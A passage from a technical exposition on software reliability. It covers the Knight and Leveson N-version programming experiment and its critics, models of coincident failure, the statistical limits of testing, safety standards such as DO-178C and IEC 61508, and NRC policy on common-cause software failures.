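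Stricter isolation would probably have made little difference. It stops mistakes from spreading between teams, but people working separately can still overlook the same case in geometry. Avizienis recommended further precautions, such as different programming languages and tools for each team. These could help against a faulty compiler, and a different language might have caught the function that returned no result, but that fault was not a shared one. Changing the language would not have helped the students notice the missing angle.

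### Programs that were supposedly too poor

Joseph, another of Avizienis's former students, claimed that the UCLA experiments had not found failure rates as high as Knight and Leveson's. The reply gives the published figures, in which a group of three fails if at least two of its members fail.

| Experiment | Versions | Test inputs | Average failure rate of one version | Average failure rate of three versions |
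| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 1,000,000 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 |
| Chen (UCLA) | 7 | 32 | not reported | 0.10 |
| Kelly (UCLA) | 18 | 100 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| NASA and four universities | 20 | 921,000 | 0.006 | 0.0002 |
| Flight control (UCLA) | 6 | 1,000 | not reported | not reported |

In Kelly's experiment, voting reduced the failure rate only from 27 to 20 per cent. Knight and Leveson concede that the comparison may be unfair, because Kelly did not choose his inputs at random and may have picked difficult ones. Even so, these figures do not support the claim that their own programs were unusually bad.

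It is harder to decide whether the programs had been tested enough. Joseph called 200 tests completely unacceptable for software on which lives depend. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedures would not have been enough for such software. They explained that the students had already tested their own programs, and that the 200 tests were only meant to confirm that the programs were fit for the experiment. More tests would have removed some of the faults whose effects they wanted to measure.

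Heavier testing would have made the programs more reliable. A program with the average failure rate has only about one chance in a thousand of passing 10,000 random tests. But the faults that remained might still have caused correlated failures. Knight and Leveson suspected that testing might even leave a larger proportion of shared faults, because people who design tests tend to overlook the same cases as people who write programs. They cited Shimeall and Leveson's study of eight programs, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures.

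*Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* gives the critics some support. It describes 20 programs with 61 distinct faults, of which fewer than 12 per cent showed any positive correlation. Most of the seven shared faults were trivial, and proper testing would easily have found them. Only two were difficult, and both came from ambiguities in the specification. The critics therefore had a point about testing, and the 1986 experiment may well have had more coincident failures than a careful manufacturer would see. But Avizienis and his colleagues had no measurements to show that better testing would make the remaining failures independent.

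### When two wrong answers differ

Joseph also disputed what should count as a failure of the whole system. Knight and Leveson counted one whenever a majority of the versions failed on the same input. Joseph argued that if two of three versions are wrong in different ways, the voter finds no majority and does not pass on a wrong answer.

Knight and Leveson replied that a system has failed if it gives no answer when one is needed. By Joseph's definition, a program that always stopped without giving an answer would be perfectly reliable. Which definition is more useful depends on the application. A railway can turn its signals red and wait, as the one in Gothenburg did, but an interceptor that does nothing while a missile approaches has failed.

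Kelly and colleagues also objected that the experiment had treated all 241 values as one block. Suppose that one version has only its 5th value wrong, another has only its 90th wrong, and a third is entirely right. As complete blocks, the three outputs all differ, so there is no majority. If the voter compares each value separately, at least two of the three versions are right every time, and the system's output is correct.

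This could have made the results look much worse than they were, but when A. J. Margosis, a graduate student at Virginia, repeated the voting value by value, the results were identical. Each value can only be yes or no, so two versions that are wrong about the same value necessarily agree, and the voter accepts their error.

### Diversity and the length of a specification

Avizienis and Lyu considered the interceptor problem too small to leave much room for different solutions. Its specification was 6 pages long, while the specification for their own flight control experiment, in which six teams used six programming languages, was 64 pages long. Knight and Leveson answered that theirs was short because they had deliberately left out any advice on how to solve the problem. The 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms. It also prescribed which intermediate results the programs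 had to compute, so that the voter could compare them as the programs ran. Avizienis and Lyu had acknowledged that parts of it were overspecified and had limited the diversity of the programs.

A voter can correct errors earlier if it compares intermediate results at several points, but all the versions must then reach the same points in the same order. This requirement makes the versions more alike, so there is less reason to expect them to contain different mistakes.

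Avizienis and Lyu emphasised how rarely two programs in the flight control experiment had the same fault. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Later tests revealed five more faults, including another identical pair. Two out of five is a much larger share than two out of 82, as Knight and Leveson noted, although five faults are too few to establish a trend.

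Their more important answer was that counting identical faults does not test independence. The voter compares outputs, so the relevant measure is how often the programs fail on the same input, which the flight control team had not published. Researchers did measure this in the NASA experiment, which used a similar development method. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* reports that work. According to Knight and Leveson, it reached the same conclusion they had, even though Kelly was one of the researchers.

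The cosine fault had shown that programs with the same fault may fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson were more puzzled that many of the faults that made programs fail on the same input seemed unrelated, and that some were in entirely different parts of the programs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined these cases and found that certain special inputs create difficulties in several parts of the problem, so programs with quite different faults can still fail on the same input.

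## Why separately written programs fail on the same inputs

Some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others, which is enough to make separately written programs fail on the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee proved this for NASA in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), a year before Knight and Leveson published their full results.

Different teams might write different programs for the same specification. Let θ(x) be the share of all these possible programs that fail on input x. If one team in ten would overlook some special case, θ is 0.1 on the inputs where that case arises, and it may be 0 on nearly all the others. Hiring a team amounts to drawing one of these programs at random.

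The probability that a single version fails is E[θ], the average of θ over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. If two teams work in complete isolation, the probability that both their programs fail on a particular input x is θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging this over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail on a random input would be (E[θ])². The actual probability is higher by Var(θ), which measures how much the difficulty varies from input to input. Unless all inputs are equally hard, this variance is positive, so separately written versions will on average fail together more often than independent ones would.

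Eckhardt and Lee compare the programs to a pair of coins tossed together under one of two equally likely conditions. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under the first condition and 0.6 under the second. Each therefore lands tails half the time overall, so if the results were independent, both would land tails on 25 per cent of tosses. The true figure is 26 per cent, the average of 0.16 and 0.36, even though neither coin affects the other.

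### A small share of hard inputs

The effect is much larger when most inputs are easy. Suppose θ is 0.1 on 1 per cent of inputs and 0 on the rest. One version fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1, and two fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1². A majority vote among three versions fails with probability 0.01 × (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³).

| | With 1 per cent hard inputs | If failures were independent |
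| --- | --- | --- |
| One version fails | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Two versions both fail | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| A vote among three fails | 0.00028 | 0.000003 |
| Improvement from voting | 3.6 times | over 300 times |

If one version fails on an input, that input must be a hard one, so the other version has a 10 per cent chance of failing on it too, compared with 0.1 per cent on an input we know nothing about.

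In Knight and Leveson's data on 27 missile-interceptor programs, a randomly chosen pair failed together on about 13 inputs in a million. If the programs failed independently, the figure would be about 0.5 in a million. The difference, 12.5 in a million, is a rough estimate of the variance, Var(θ). When one program failed, a second program chosen at random also failed about 1.8 per cent of the time, 26 times its usual rate.

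The model already assumes the teams work in perfect isolation, so the stricter isolation Avizienis wanted would not have made the versions independent.

The theorem is about averages, as Eckhardt and Lee point out, so two particular programs may never fail on the same input. It is also hard to use for prediction because, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) note in *Modelling software design diversity*, measuring θ for even one input would take a large number of separately written programs, which no ordinary project has. An engineer with two versions knows that assuming independence is probably too optimistic, but can't tell by how much.

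### When extra versions stop helping

Eckhardt and Lee estimated how many versions a critical system might need. Nobody had measured how difficulty varies across inputs, so they made up a plausible distribution. In their example, every program is right on 98.98 per cent of inputs, 10 per cent of programs fail on the hardest inputs, and an average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. Reducing the failure rate below one in a billion would take 5 versions if they failed independently, but 17 under the model.

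Voting makes failure more likely on some inputs. If 60 per cent of all programs would get an input wrong, a vote among three gets it wrong 65 per cent of the time, and the figure approaches 100 per cent as versions are added. Such inputs keep the system's failure rate above a minimum, however many versions vote. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, seven versions is the best number, and adding more makes the system less reliable. If θ, the proportion of programs that would get a given input wrong, never exceeds 0.5, voting is on average at least as good as using a single version.

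Separately written programs can fail on the same inputs even when their average failure rate is low. A program that fails on one input in a million may do so because most programmers misread the same sentence of the specification.

### Teams that find different things hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams work in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed for different development methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. A project that requires its teams to use different methods is said to force diversity. Each method has its own difficulty function, and for one program from method A and one from method B

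P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard with one method tend to be hard with the other. It can also be negative, in which case the pair is more reliable than it would be if the two programs failed independently.

Suppose, as before, that each method has θ = 0.1 on 1 per cent of inputs and θ = 0 on the rest, but that the hard inputs may differ between methods.

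| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Probability that both fail | Compared with independence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 per cent | 0.0001 | 100 times as often |
| 50 per cent | 0.00005 | 50 times as often |
| 10 per cent | 0.00001 | 10 times as often |
| 1 per cent | 0.000001 | the same |
| none | 0 | never |

Forcing diversity therefore helps even when the programs' failures are far from independent. A mixed pair is always at least as good as the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair, because the average of (θ_A − θ_B)² cannot be negative.

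Adding a poor method for the sake of variety can still be a mistake. If B's programs fail on 20 per cent of inputs regardless of difficulty, they fail independently of A's, and a pair with one program from each method fails together with probability 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002. Two programs from method A would fail together half as often.

Diversity can also make a majority vote among three programs less reliable. Suppose that fog, frost and hail each occur on 1 input in 1,000, never together. Method A's programs always fail in fog and frost, B's in frost and hail, and C's in fog and hail. Three programs from the same method would all fail on the same 2 inputs in 1,000, and so would their vote. With one program from each method, two of the three fail in each kind of weather, so the vote fails on 3 inputs in 1,000. Littlewood and colleagues warn that such cases exist, although they recommend forcing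 diversity as a general policy.

Showing that a real pair has a negative covariance would take far more data than a project normally has. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the data from the 1986 experiment and a negative one in an experiment by Knight and Ammann, who had deliberately put errors into programs. Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case contrived, and establishing it took 13 programs of one kind and 29 of the other.

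An engineer could instead test the finished pair directly. If each version fails on 1 input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both will fail together on 1 input in a million. To be 99 per cent confident that the pair does better than that, the engineer would need about 4.6 million representative tests without a joint failure. Those tests would establish the pair's reliability without any argument about diversity.

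It may be more practical to look for a specific reason why two faults cannot coincide. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a study of reactor protection programs written in England, Norway and Finland, in which researchers switched individual faults on and off and measured how often each pair caused failures together. Some pairs did so far more often than independence predicts, and others far less. In the most favourable pairs, one program's fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1 and the other's could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so the two faults could never make both programs wrong about the same value at once.

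The largest body of evidence on forced diversity comes from the Online Judge, a website that automatically marks programmers' solutions to set problems. Meine van der Meulen and Miguel Revilla analysed 36,123 programs for one problem in 2008, and later 89,402 programs for 60 problems. Some mistakes were more common in certain programming languages, so the failures of two programs tended to be less correlated when they were written in different languages.

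Bishop had concluded from earlier experiments that the choice of language had little to do with shared faults. Those experiments had at most a few versions in each language, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. However, the Online Judge problems are short puzzles, and a language that prevents slips in a puzzle may not help with a misunderstood requirement in a large control system.

### Different faults on the same inputs

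The model does not explain why an input is hard. One reason is that a special case can cause trouble in several parts of a problem, as Brilliant, Knight and Leveson found in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990).

Three radar points on one straight line are such a case. They form an ambiguous angle, which some of the students mishandled. They also form a triangle with no area, which makes a common formula for the circle through three points divide by zero. If one programmer mishandles the angle and another mishandles the circle, their mistakes are unrelated and in separate routines, yet both programs may fail when the points line up. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor changes to how the teams worked would not greatly reduce such failures.

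Bishop describes another cause, called error masking, which can make failures coincide even when the underlying errors are independent. Suppose a program sounds an alarm if any of several conditions holds. An error in one condition makes no difference if another condition has already set off the alarm. If the other conditions are all false on only 10 per cent of inputs, and each of two programs miscalculates a condition on 1 input in 100, each program will visibly fail on 1 in 1,000. Both will fail on 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the rate expected if the visible failures were independent.

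The interceptor specification contains many either-or combinations of this kind. Bishop estimates that masking could make coincident failures ten to a hundred times as frequent as independence predicts, and suggests that the interceptor problem may be something of a worst case. This is a good reason not to apply the exact figures from the 1986 experiment to other software. But Bishop adds that some masking occurs in all programs, because any "if" statement can hide an error in the branch it does not take.

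ORA's *Verifying Launch Interceptor Routines With the Asymptotic Method* (1994) questions whether all the recorded failures were real. When a distance is very close to a limit, a correct program may find it above the limit or not, depending on how it rounds. The specification also has places where a tiny change in input can abruptly change the required result. For example, one condition uses the distance from a point to the line through two other points. If those two points coincide, the program must use the distance to their shared location, but if they are very slightly apart, the distance to the line can be anything from zero up to that value.

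The comparison function that all the students shared was meant to prevent disputes about rounding. The cosine fault is the clearest remaining candidate for a rounding problem, and it caused only eight of the 1,255 coincident failures. Overlooking one of the two possible angles for points on a line is an ordinary mistake, however the program rounds. ORA's objection may reduce the number of faults, but it probably does not show that the programs failed independently.

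### One navigation problem, written 54 times

In the NASA experiment of 1985, sixty programmers at four universities wrote 20 versions of a program for an aircraft's navigation system. The system has eight accelerometers mounted on four triangular faces, and the program has to work out which accelerometers have failed and calculate the aircraft's acceleration from the rest.

Estimates of how much voting reduced failures differ widely. Knight and Leveson quote failure rates of 0.006 for one version and 0.0002 for three, a 30-fold improvement, but Bishop reports that an unbiased estimate gives only a fourfold one. Depending on the operating mode, 60 to 80 per cent of the groups of three corrected every failure, while the worst 10 per cent reduced failures by a fifth or less. Because the results were so uneven, the average depends heavily on how the analyst weights the operating modes, which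 may explain some of the disagreement.

Most of the poor results came from nearly identical faults, but one pair of different faults also often caused failures on the same inputs. Both were in the code that detects failed sensors. When a sensor fails, one program may discard too many sensors and another too few, and both then calculate the wrong acceleration. A failing sensor is hard to handle correctly, so different programming mistakes can cause failures on the same input.

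Seventeen years later, 34 teams of undergraduates in Hong Kong wrote programs for the same problem, using a corrected specification. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) reports five kinds of fault that had also occurred in the NASA programs. For example, each program was supposed to keep only the last 12 bits of a sensor reading. Eleven NASA teams and four Hong Kong teams left out this step, although the two groups worked in different decades, countries and programming languages.

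The display produced the most shared faults, although it was one of the simplest parts of the program. Thirteen of the 34 Hong Kong teams made the same kind of mistake in setting its mode, possibly because it seemed too easy to need much attention. In the model, a "hard" input is one that many programs get wrong, which can happen because programmers were careless as well as because the geometry is complicated.

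The Hong Kong team removed these faults with about 1,200 acceptance tests and then ran every program on 100,000 new random inputs. Thirty of the 34 never failed. Of the other four, version 32 failed twice, version 22 failed 618 times, version 34 failed 1,351 times and version 29 failed 2,760 times. Multiplying the failure rates of each pair gives the number of coincident failures to expect if the programs were independent. (Version 32 failed too rarely to matter.)

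| Pair of versions | Coincident failures expected | Coincident failures observed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 and 29 | 17 | 0 |
| 22 and 34 | 8 | 25 |
| 29 and 34 | 37 | 32 |
| Total | 62 | 57 |

The total is close to what we would expect if failures were independent, but only because the differences between pairs cancel out. Versions 22 and 34 failed together three times as often as expected because both miscalculated when detecting failed sensors. Versions 22 and 29 never failed together. All of version 29's failures occurred in exceptional conditions, where version 22 failed only 29 times. Forced diversity is meant to produce this kind of separation, but here it arose by luck.

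Cai and colleagues report that a vote among three programs made the system 900 to 20,000 times as reliable as a single program. Those figures are too high because they counted each coincident failure in only one group of three, although any two programs appear together in 32 such groups. Correcting this lowers their simplest estimate from about 15,000 times to about 460.

Even a 460-fold improvement is far better than the 19-fold improvement in the 1986 experiment. The UCLA critics had said that a mature specification and proper testing would remove most shared faults, and this result supports them more strongly than any they cited. But only four programs failed, and one of them, version 34, was so badly written that it contained hard-coded answers for particular test cases. With so few failing programs, another set of 34 programs might give a very different figure.

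### Several versions or one good one

Les Hatton argued in *IEEE Software* in 1997 that several versions of a program are a better investment than one very good version. He accepted that versions can fail on the same inputs, but argued that voting among them still improved reliability in Knight and Leveson's data more than developers knew how to improve a single program.

Testing has diminishing returns, which supports Hatton's case. Tests tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it achieves less. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which a third of the known faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Removing one of those faults hardly improves the program, whereas a second version may protect against many of them at once.

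The gain from a second version can be modest, however. In an experiment with professional programmers, also cited by Littlewood and colleagues, a backup version prevented about 70 per cent of the main version's failures. A project that doubled its costs by adding such a backup would get a system that failed about a third as often. Littlewood and colleagues found too little public data to say whether spending the same money on one version would have done better, and Hatton's argument depends on that comparison.

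Bishop's calculations suggest that developers need not choose between diversity and quality, because voting reduces risk by a larger factor when the individual programs are better. In the worst case, all faulty versions contain the same fault. If each version then has a 50 per cent chance of being fault-free, a majority of three has the same chance, so voting gains nothing. If each has a 90 per cent chance, voting reduces the risk of a fault from 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent, and at 99 per cent it reduces the risk from 1 per cent to 0.03 per cent.

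### Common causes in hardware

Duplicated hardware has the same problem. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triple system. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 burst over Iowa, and the damage disabled all three hydraulic systems. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning also applies to hardware, with the surroundings in place of the input. A heatwave makes every pump in a building more likely to fail, so the pumps fail together more often than their average failure rates suggest.

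Engineers often allow for duplicated parts failing together by using a beta factor, the share of one part's failures that also affect the other. Typical values are between 1 and 10 per cent. If each of two pumps fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and beta is 5 per cent, both will fail on about 5 demands in 100,000, which is 50 times as often as if they failed independently. Beta for an average pair of interceptor programs was 1.8 per cent, so by this measure they were no worse than much duplicated machinery.

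Engineers can estimate the chance that two pumps will fail together better than they can for two programs. A manufacturer may have records of thousands of similar pumps, but nobody has a comparable record for two new programs. Engineers can also see many of the causes that could make both pumps fail, and can guard against some of them by putting the pumps in separate rooms with separate power supplies. In some plants, two protection systems measure different things, such as temperature and pressure. Littlewood and colleagues caution that this reduces shared sensor failures but does not show that the two systems' programs contain unrelated mistakes.

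Programs can sometimes be kept from failing together in a similar way, by running them under slightly different conditions. Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, ran two identical copies of its software on machines that were out of step with each other. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the second copy carried on after 82 per cent of the failures caused by software, because many faults took effect only in a particular internal state that the other machine was not in. Ammann and Knight slightly changed inputs that had caused the interceptor programs to fail, then ran the programs again. For some faults the second attempt always succeeded, and for others it failed 99 per cent of the time.

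## What safety-critical software relies on instead

The simplest way to learn how often a program fails, or how often two versions fail together, is to run the software many times and count the failures. This works well for a mail program, but regulators may want evidence that an aircraft's flight controls will fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours, and nobody can test for that long.

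### How much testing a claim needs

If a program fails on a random input with probability p, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below p, an engineer needs enough tests that a program with a failure probability of p would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing them all:

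e^(−np) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3 / p

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that software fails on fewer than one in 1,000 inputs takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. For 99 per cent confidence, it takes about 4,600.

The formula also works for hours of continuous running. To claim less than one failure in a billion hours, the engineer needs three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies side by side would still take about 34 years.

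*Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) applies this arithmetic to the four safety integrity levels of IEC 61508. The standard sets separate limits for equipment that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown system, and equipment that works continuously.

| Level | Failures allowed per demand | Failure-free demands needed | Failures allowed per hour | Failure-free running needed |
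| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 340 years |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

Engineers can simulate 30,000 emergencies for a shutdown system, but they can accumulate thousands of years of continuous operation only if a very large number of copies are already in use.

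*Reasoning About the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains why aviation requires each catastrophic failure to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10 million hours in total. If each aircraft has ten critical systems and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 possible catastrophes, and each must be rarer than one in a billion hours for none to be likely in the fleet's lifetime. Even if the whole fleet flew until retirement without any of these failures, its record would only support a claim of one failure in 3.3 million hours, which is 300 times weaker than required.

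The formula also depends on conditions that are easy to break. According to Ladkin, the inputs in the tests must occur with exactly the same frequencies as in service, somebody must notice every failure, and earlier runs must not affect later ones. He describes software whose developers had deliberately avoided using GPS signals. It soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, a problem that no number of failure-free hours without a jammer nearby would have revealed.

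*A Direct Path to Dependable Software* argues that programmers should feel less confident after finding and fixing a batch of faults, though they often feel more so, because the faults they found are evidence that there are more. By its figures, claiming a failure rate of one in 1,000 inputs with 99 per cent confidence takes about 5,000 tests if none of them fails, but nearer to 20,000 further tests if testing has already revealed ten faults.

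### Attempts to get round the limit

In 1993 the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined the obvious ways to shorten the tests and found that none shortened them nearly enough. Their paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, begins with reliability growth models, which use a program's past improvement to predict its future failure rate. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth, and the fitted trend divided it by about four with each repair. On that trend, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target for a flight control system, and they would have to wait about 340,000 years for the last fault to cause a failure.

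Butler and Finelli then considered voting among three versions. Suppose that each version runs once a second and fails on one run in a million. If the versions fail independently, the vote fails about once in 100 million hours:

3 × (10^−6)² × 3,600 ≈ 10^−8 per hour

Each version needs only a few million test runs, so assuming the versions fail independently, a feasible amount of testing seems enough to support a claim of extraordinary reliability. Without that assumption, the three versions could fail together anywhere from never to about once in 100 hours. The engineer has to measure how often they actually fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

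A long test without coincident failures can be misleading. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and that two fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting a hundred years would have a more than 90 per cent chance of producing no coincident failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would expect the vote to fail about once in 3 billion hours, but the true rate would be more than 300 times higher. Experiments like Knight and Leveson's can therefore refute independence but not establish it at the failure rates that matter for aircraft.

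Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking what a person should believe after a period without failures. If someone starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure, they should assign a probability of t/(t + s) to another s hours without one. After a failure-free year, the chance of a second is only a half. The chance of a failure in the next hour falls to one in a billion only after about a billion failure-free hours.

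An assessor who already has good reason to trust the program can draw a stronger conclusion from the same tests. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) considers an assessor who will commit to only a few prior beliefs, and finds the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them. For example, suppose the assessor's only prior belief is 90 per cent confidence that the program has no faults. After n demands without a failure, the chance that the next one fails is at most about 0.04/n, compared with roughly 1/n for an assessor with no prior opinion.

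This is a 25-fold improvement, but after a year of continuous testing the claim would still be thousands of times weaker than one failure in a billion hours. The improvement also depends on the 90 per cent figure, which has to come from how people wrote and checked the program because tests cannot supply it.

### Standards that grade the work

Aviation authorities accept software developed under DO-178C, a standard that grades programs from Level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to Level E, where a failure would not affect safety. Developers must meet 71 objectives at Level A and 26 at Level D. The objectives include tracing each piece of code to a requirement. At the higher levels, people other than the programmers must check much of the work.

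At Level A, the tests must also show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. This is stricter than running every line, but it can still miss faults. The faulty dose program above gives no medicine to a child of exactly 15 kilograms, yet two tests, at 10 and 20 kilograms, satisfy the rule because each comparison is true in one test and false in the other. Testing boundary values, which the standard separately advises, would catch that fault. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* calls the coverage rule extremely costly and notes that studies had yet to confirm its benefits.

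IEC 61508 also grades software on four levels, with higher levels requiring stricter development methods. Each level has a target failure rate, but as Ladkin points out, these targets apply to random failures of a complete safety function, including its hardware, and the standard treats software failures as systematic. A "Level 4" program has therefore been developed with the strictest methods, but its failure rate may never have been measured.

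Both standards are based on the assumption that more careful work leaves fewer dangerous faults. This is surely right in general, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) judged that certification schemes had a mixed record and some were counterproductive. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* gives the example of a certified radiotherapy machine that delivered fatal overdoses in Panama in 2001. Littlewood and Rushby view the aviation standard more favourably, and argue that experience in service supports using its higher levels where failures must be extremely rare. But they admit that engineers usually know very little about how much any development method improves reliability, even on average.

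A software manager cannot calculate how moving a project from Level B to Level A will change its failure rate, whereas a structural engineer can calculate how much strength a beam gains from doubling its thickness. For this reason, some authorities instead ask developers for a safety case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system has the properties that matter. An outside assessor can then challenge the argument directly.

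### Small parts, proofs and interlocks

A safety case is much easier to write if only a small part of the system can do serious harm. A radiotherapy machine must never give an overdose, but it can safely refuse to start. Its designers can enforce the dose limit in a small, separate part and leave scheduling and record-keeping to the rest. Some pacemakers similarly use a simple hardware circuit as a backup for more complicated software. A small part is easier to test thoroughly, and sometimes a proof can cover every input. This works only if the other parts cannot interfere with it, for example by overwriting the memory that stores the dose limit.

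A correct proof covers all the cases, so it has no equivalent of a 95 per cent confidence level. But it can show only that a program meets its specification, so it would probably not have saved the Mars Polar Lander.

A mechanical interlock is perhaps the closest equivalent to spare steel in a structure, because it can block a dangerous action whatever software fault caused it. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses. Its maker had replaced the hardware interlocks of an earlier model, the Therac-20, with software. The Therac-20's software had one of the same faults, but when the fault took effect, the hardware protection blew a fuse and no patient received an overdose.

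An interlock can also cause an accident if its designers measure the wrong thing. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw. Its software allowed reverse thrust only when the wheels were turning, to prevent pilots from using it in the air. The tyres skimmed over the water without turning, so the software blocked reverse thrust, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* suggests that the designers might have found the flaw if they had written the requirement in terms of whether the aircraft was on the ground.

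A backup is more useful if it works differently from the system it replaces, though it does not need to be mechanical. In September 2004, controllers in southern California lost radio contact with the aircraft in their area because a timer in their communication system had counted down to zero. According to the National Research Council, the aviation authority knew about the fault and had ordered a restart every 30 days, but nobody had carried it out. The backup system failed within a minute of being switched on. Aircraft came too close together at least five times, and onboard collision-avoidance equipment prevented any crashes.

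### Hazards of the whole system

Parts that each meet their requirements can still be dangerous in combination, so checking each part separately is not enough. In hazard analysis, engineers list the conditions that could cause an accident, such as an engine running out of fuel, and work backwards from each condition to every part that could contribute to it.

In February 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in one engine for lack of fuel, and a second engine began to falter. Other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the aircraft used whichever seemed healthier. Both had known faults, and the one in use could not send commands to the pumps. A separate device detected the low fuel, but the warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace the incident to a mistaken idea of what made a fuel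 computer healthy, which appeared in the requirements for several parts.

They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, because this would reveal the danger much earlier and depends less on the cause. Engineers could derive such a check from the hazard without predicting that a computer would lose contact with the pumps. But they would still have to think of the hazard itself, and checks derived from a list of hazards don't protect against unlisted ones the way a safety margin can.

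### Designing for the shared fault

Nuclear regulators ask designers to assume that the software in every copy of a safety system fails at once, and to work out whether the plant could withstand it. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which reviewers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) follow, acknowledges that engineers cannot fully test digital systems unless they are fairly simple. Engineers also cannot use ordinary design analysis to predict how likely a shared software failure is, but they can study its consequences.

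The applicant goes through each accident in the plant's safety report. Suppose a pipe bursts and a common fault disables every copy of the digital protection system. The applicant has to work out whether something else would shut the reactor down in time, such as a separate trip system or an operator at a manual switch. This backup may do the job in a different way and need not meet the strictest equipment standards, but the applicant must explain why the same fault is unlikely to disable it. The analysis also has to cover shared faults that start safety equipment when it isn't needed.

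The NRC requires less margin for a burst pipe combined with a shared software failure than for a burst pipe alone. It regards the shared software failure as beyond the events a plant must normally withstand, so applicants can assume realistic starting temperatures and pressures instead of pessimistic ones.

US policy has become more flexible. Under the NRC's 1993 policy, if a shared failure could disable a safety function, the plant had to have a different means of performing that function or another function that would serve in its place. Since 2023, the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* has also allowed applicants to use risk assessments to show that they don't need a different system, either because other measures are adequate or because the failure would contribute little to the plant's overall risk. The second argument is hard to make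 well because it may require estimating the probability of the shared failure, which the NRC considers unpredictable by ordinary means. Applicants can avoid making that estimate by assuming that the software will fail and showing that the risk is still low.

The policy also calls for controls in the main control room that do not depend on the digital system, so that operators can start the most important safety functions by hand. Applicants may propose an equally safe alternative. All this is guidance for reviewers, and applicants can satisfy the underlying regulations in other ways. One of those regulations requires two independent systems, based on different design principles, for controlling the nuclear reaction.

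The NRC is changing its rules again. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) reports a broad plan to remove outdated requirements and rely more on estimates of risk. In November 2026 the NRC also published draft guidance to encourage plants to install digital protection systems. According to *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (Headwaters Wire, 2026), the draft removes wording that plant owners had read as barring them from replacing these systems without prior approval. Owners would still have to assess the danger of a common-cause software failure. The draft is open for comment until 20 December.

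### A complex system and a possibly perfect backup

A backup with a different design reduces the danger, but multiplying the two systems' failure rates is not a safe way to estimate by how much, because a difficult input may make both fail. Littlewood and Rushby found a way around this problem for one kind of design.

Sizewell B has two systems that can shut down the reactor, and either can do so alone. The main one, A, runs about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults, so its target was at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The backup, B, is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might never fail because of a design fault. Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect". (They leave out hardware breakdowns, which engineers understand better.)

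Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect, which means that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. If B is perfect, the reactor always shuts down. The two systems can therefore fail together only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B fails every time A does, which gives

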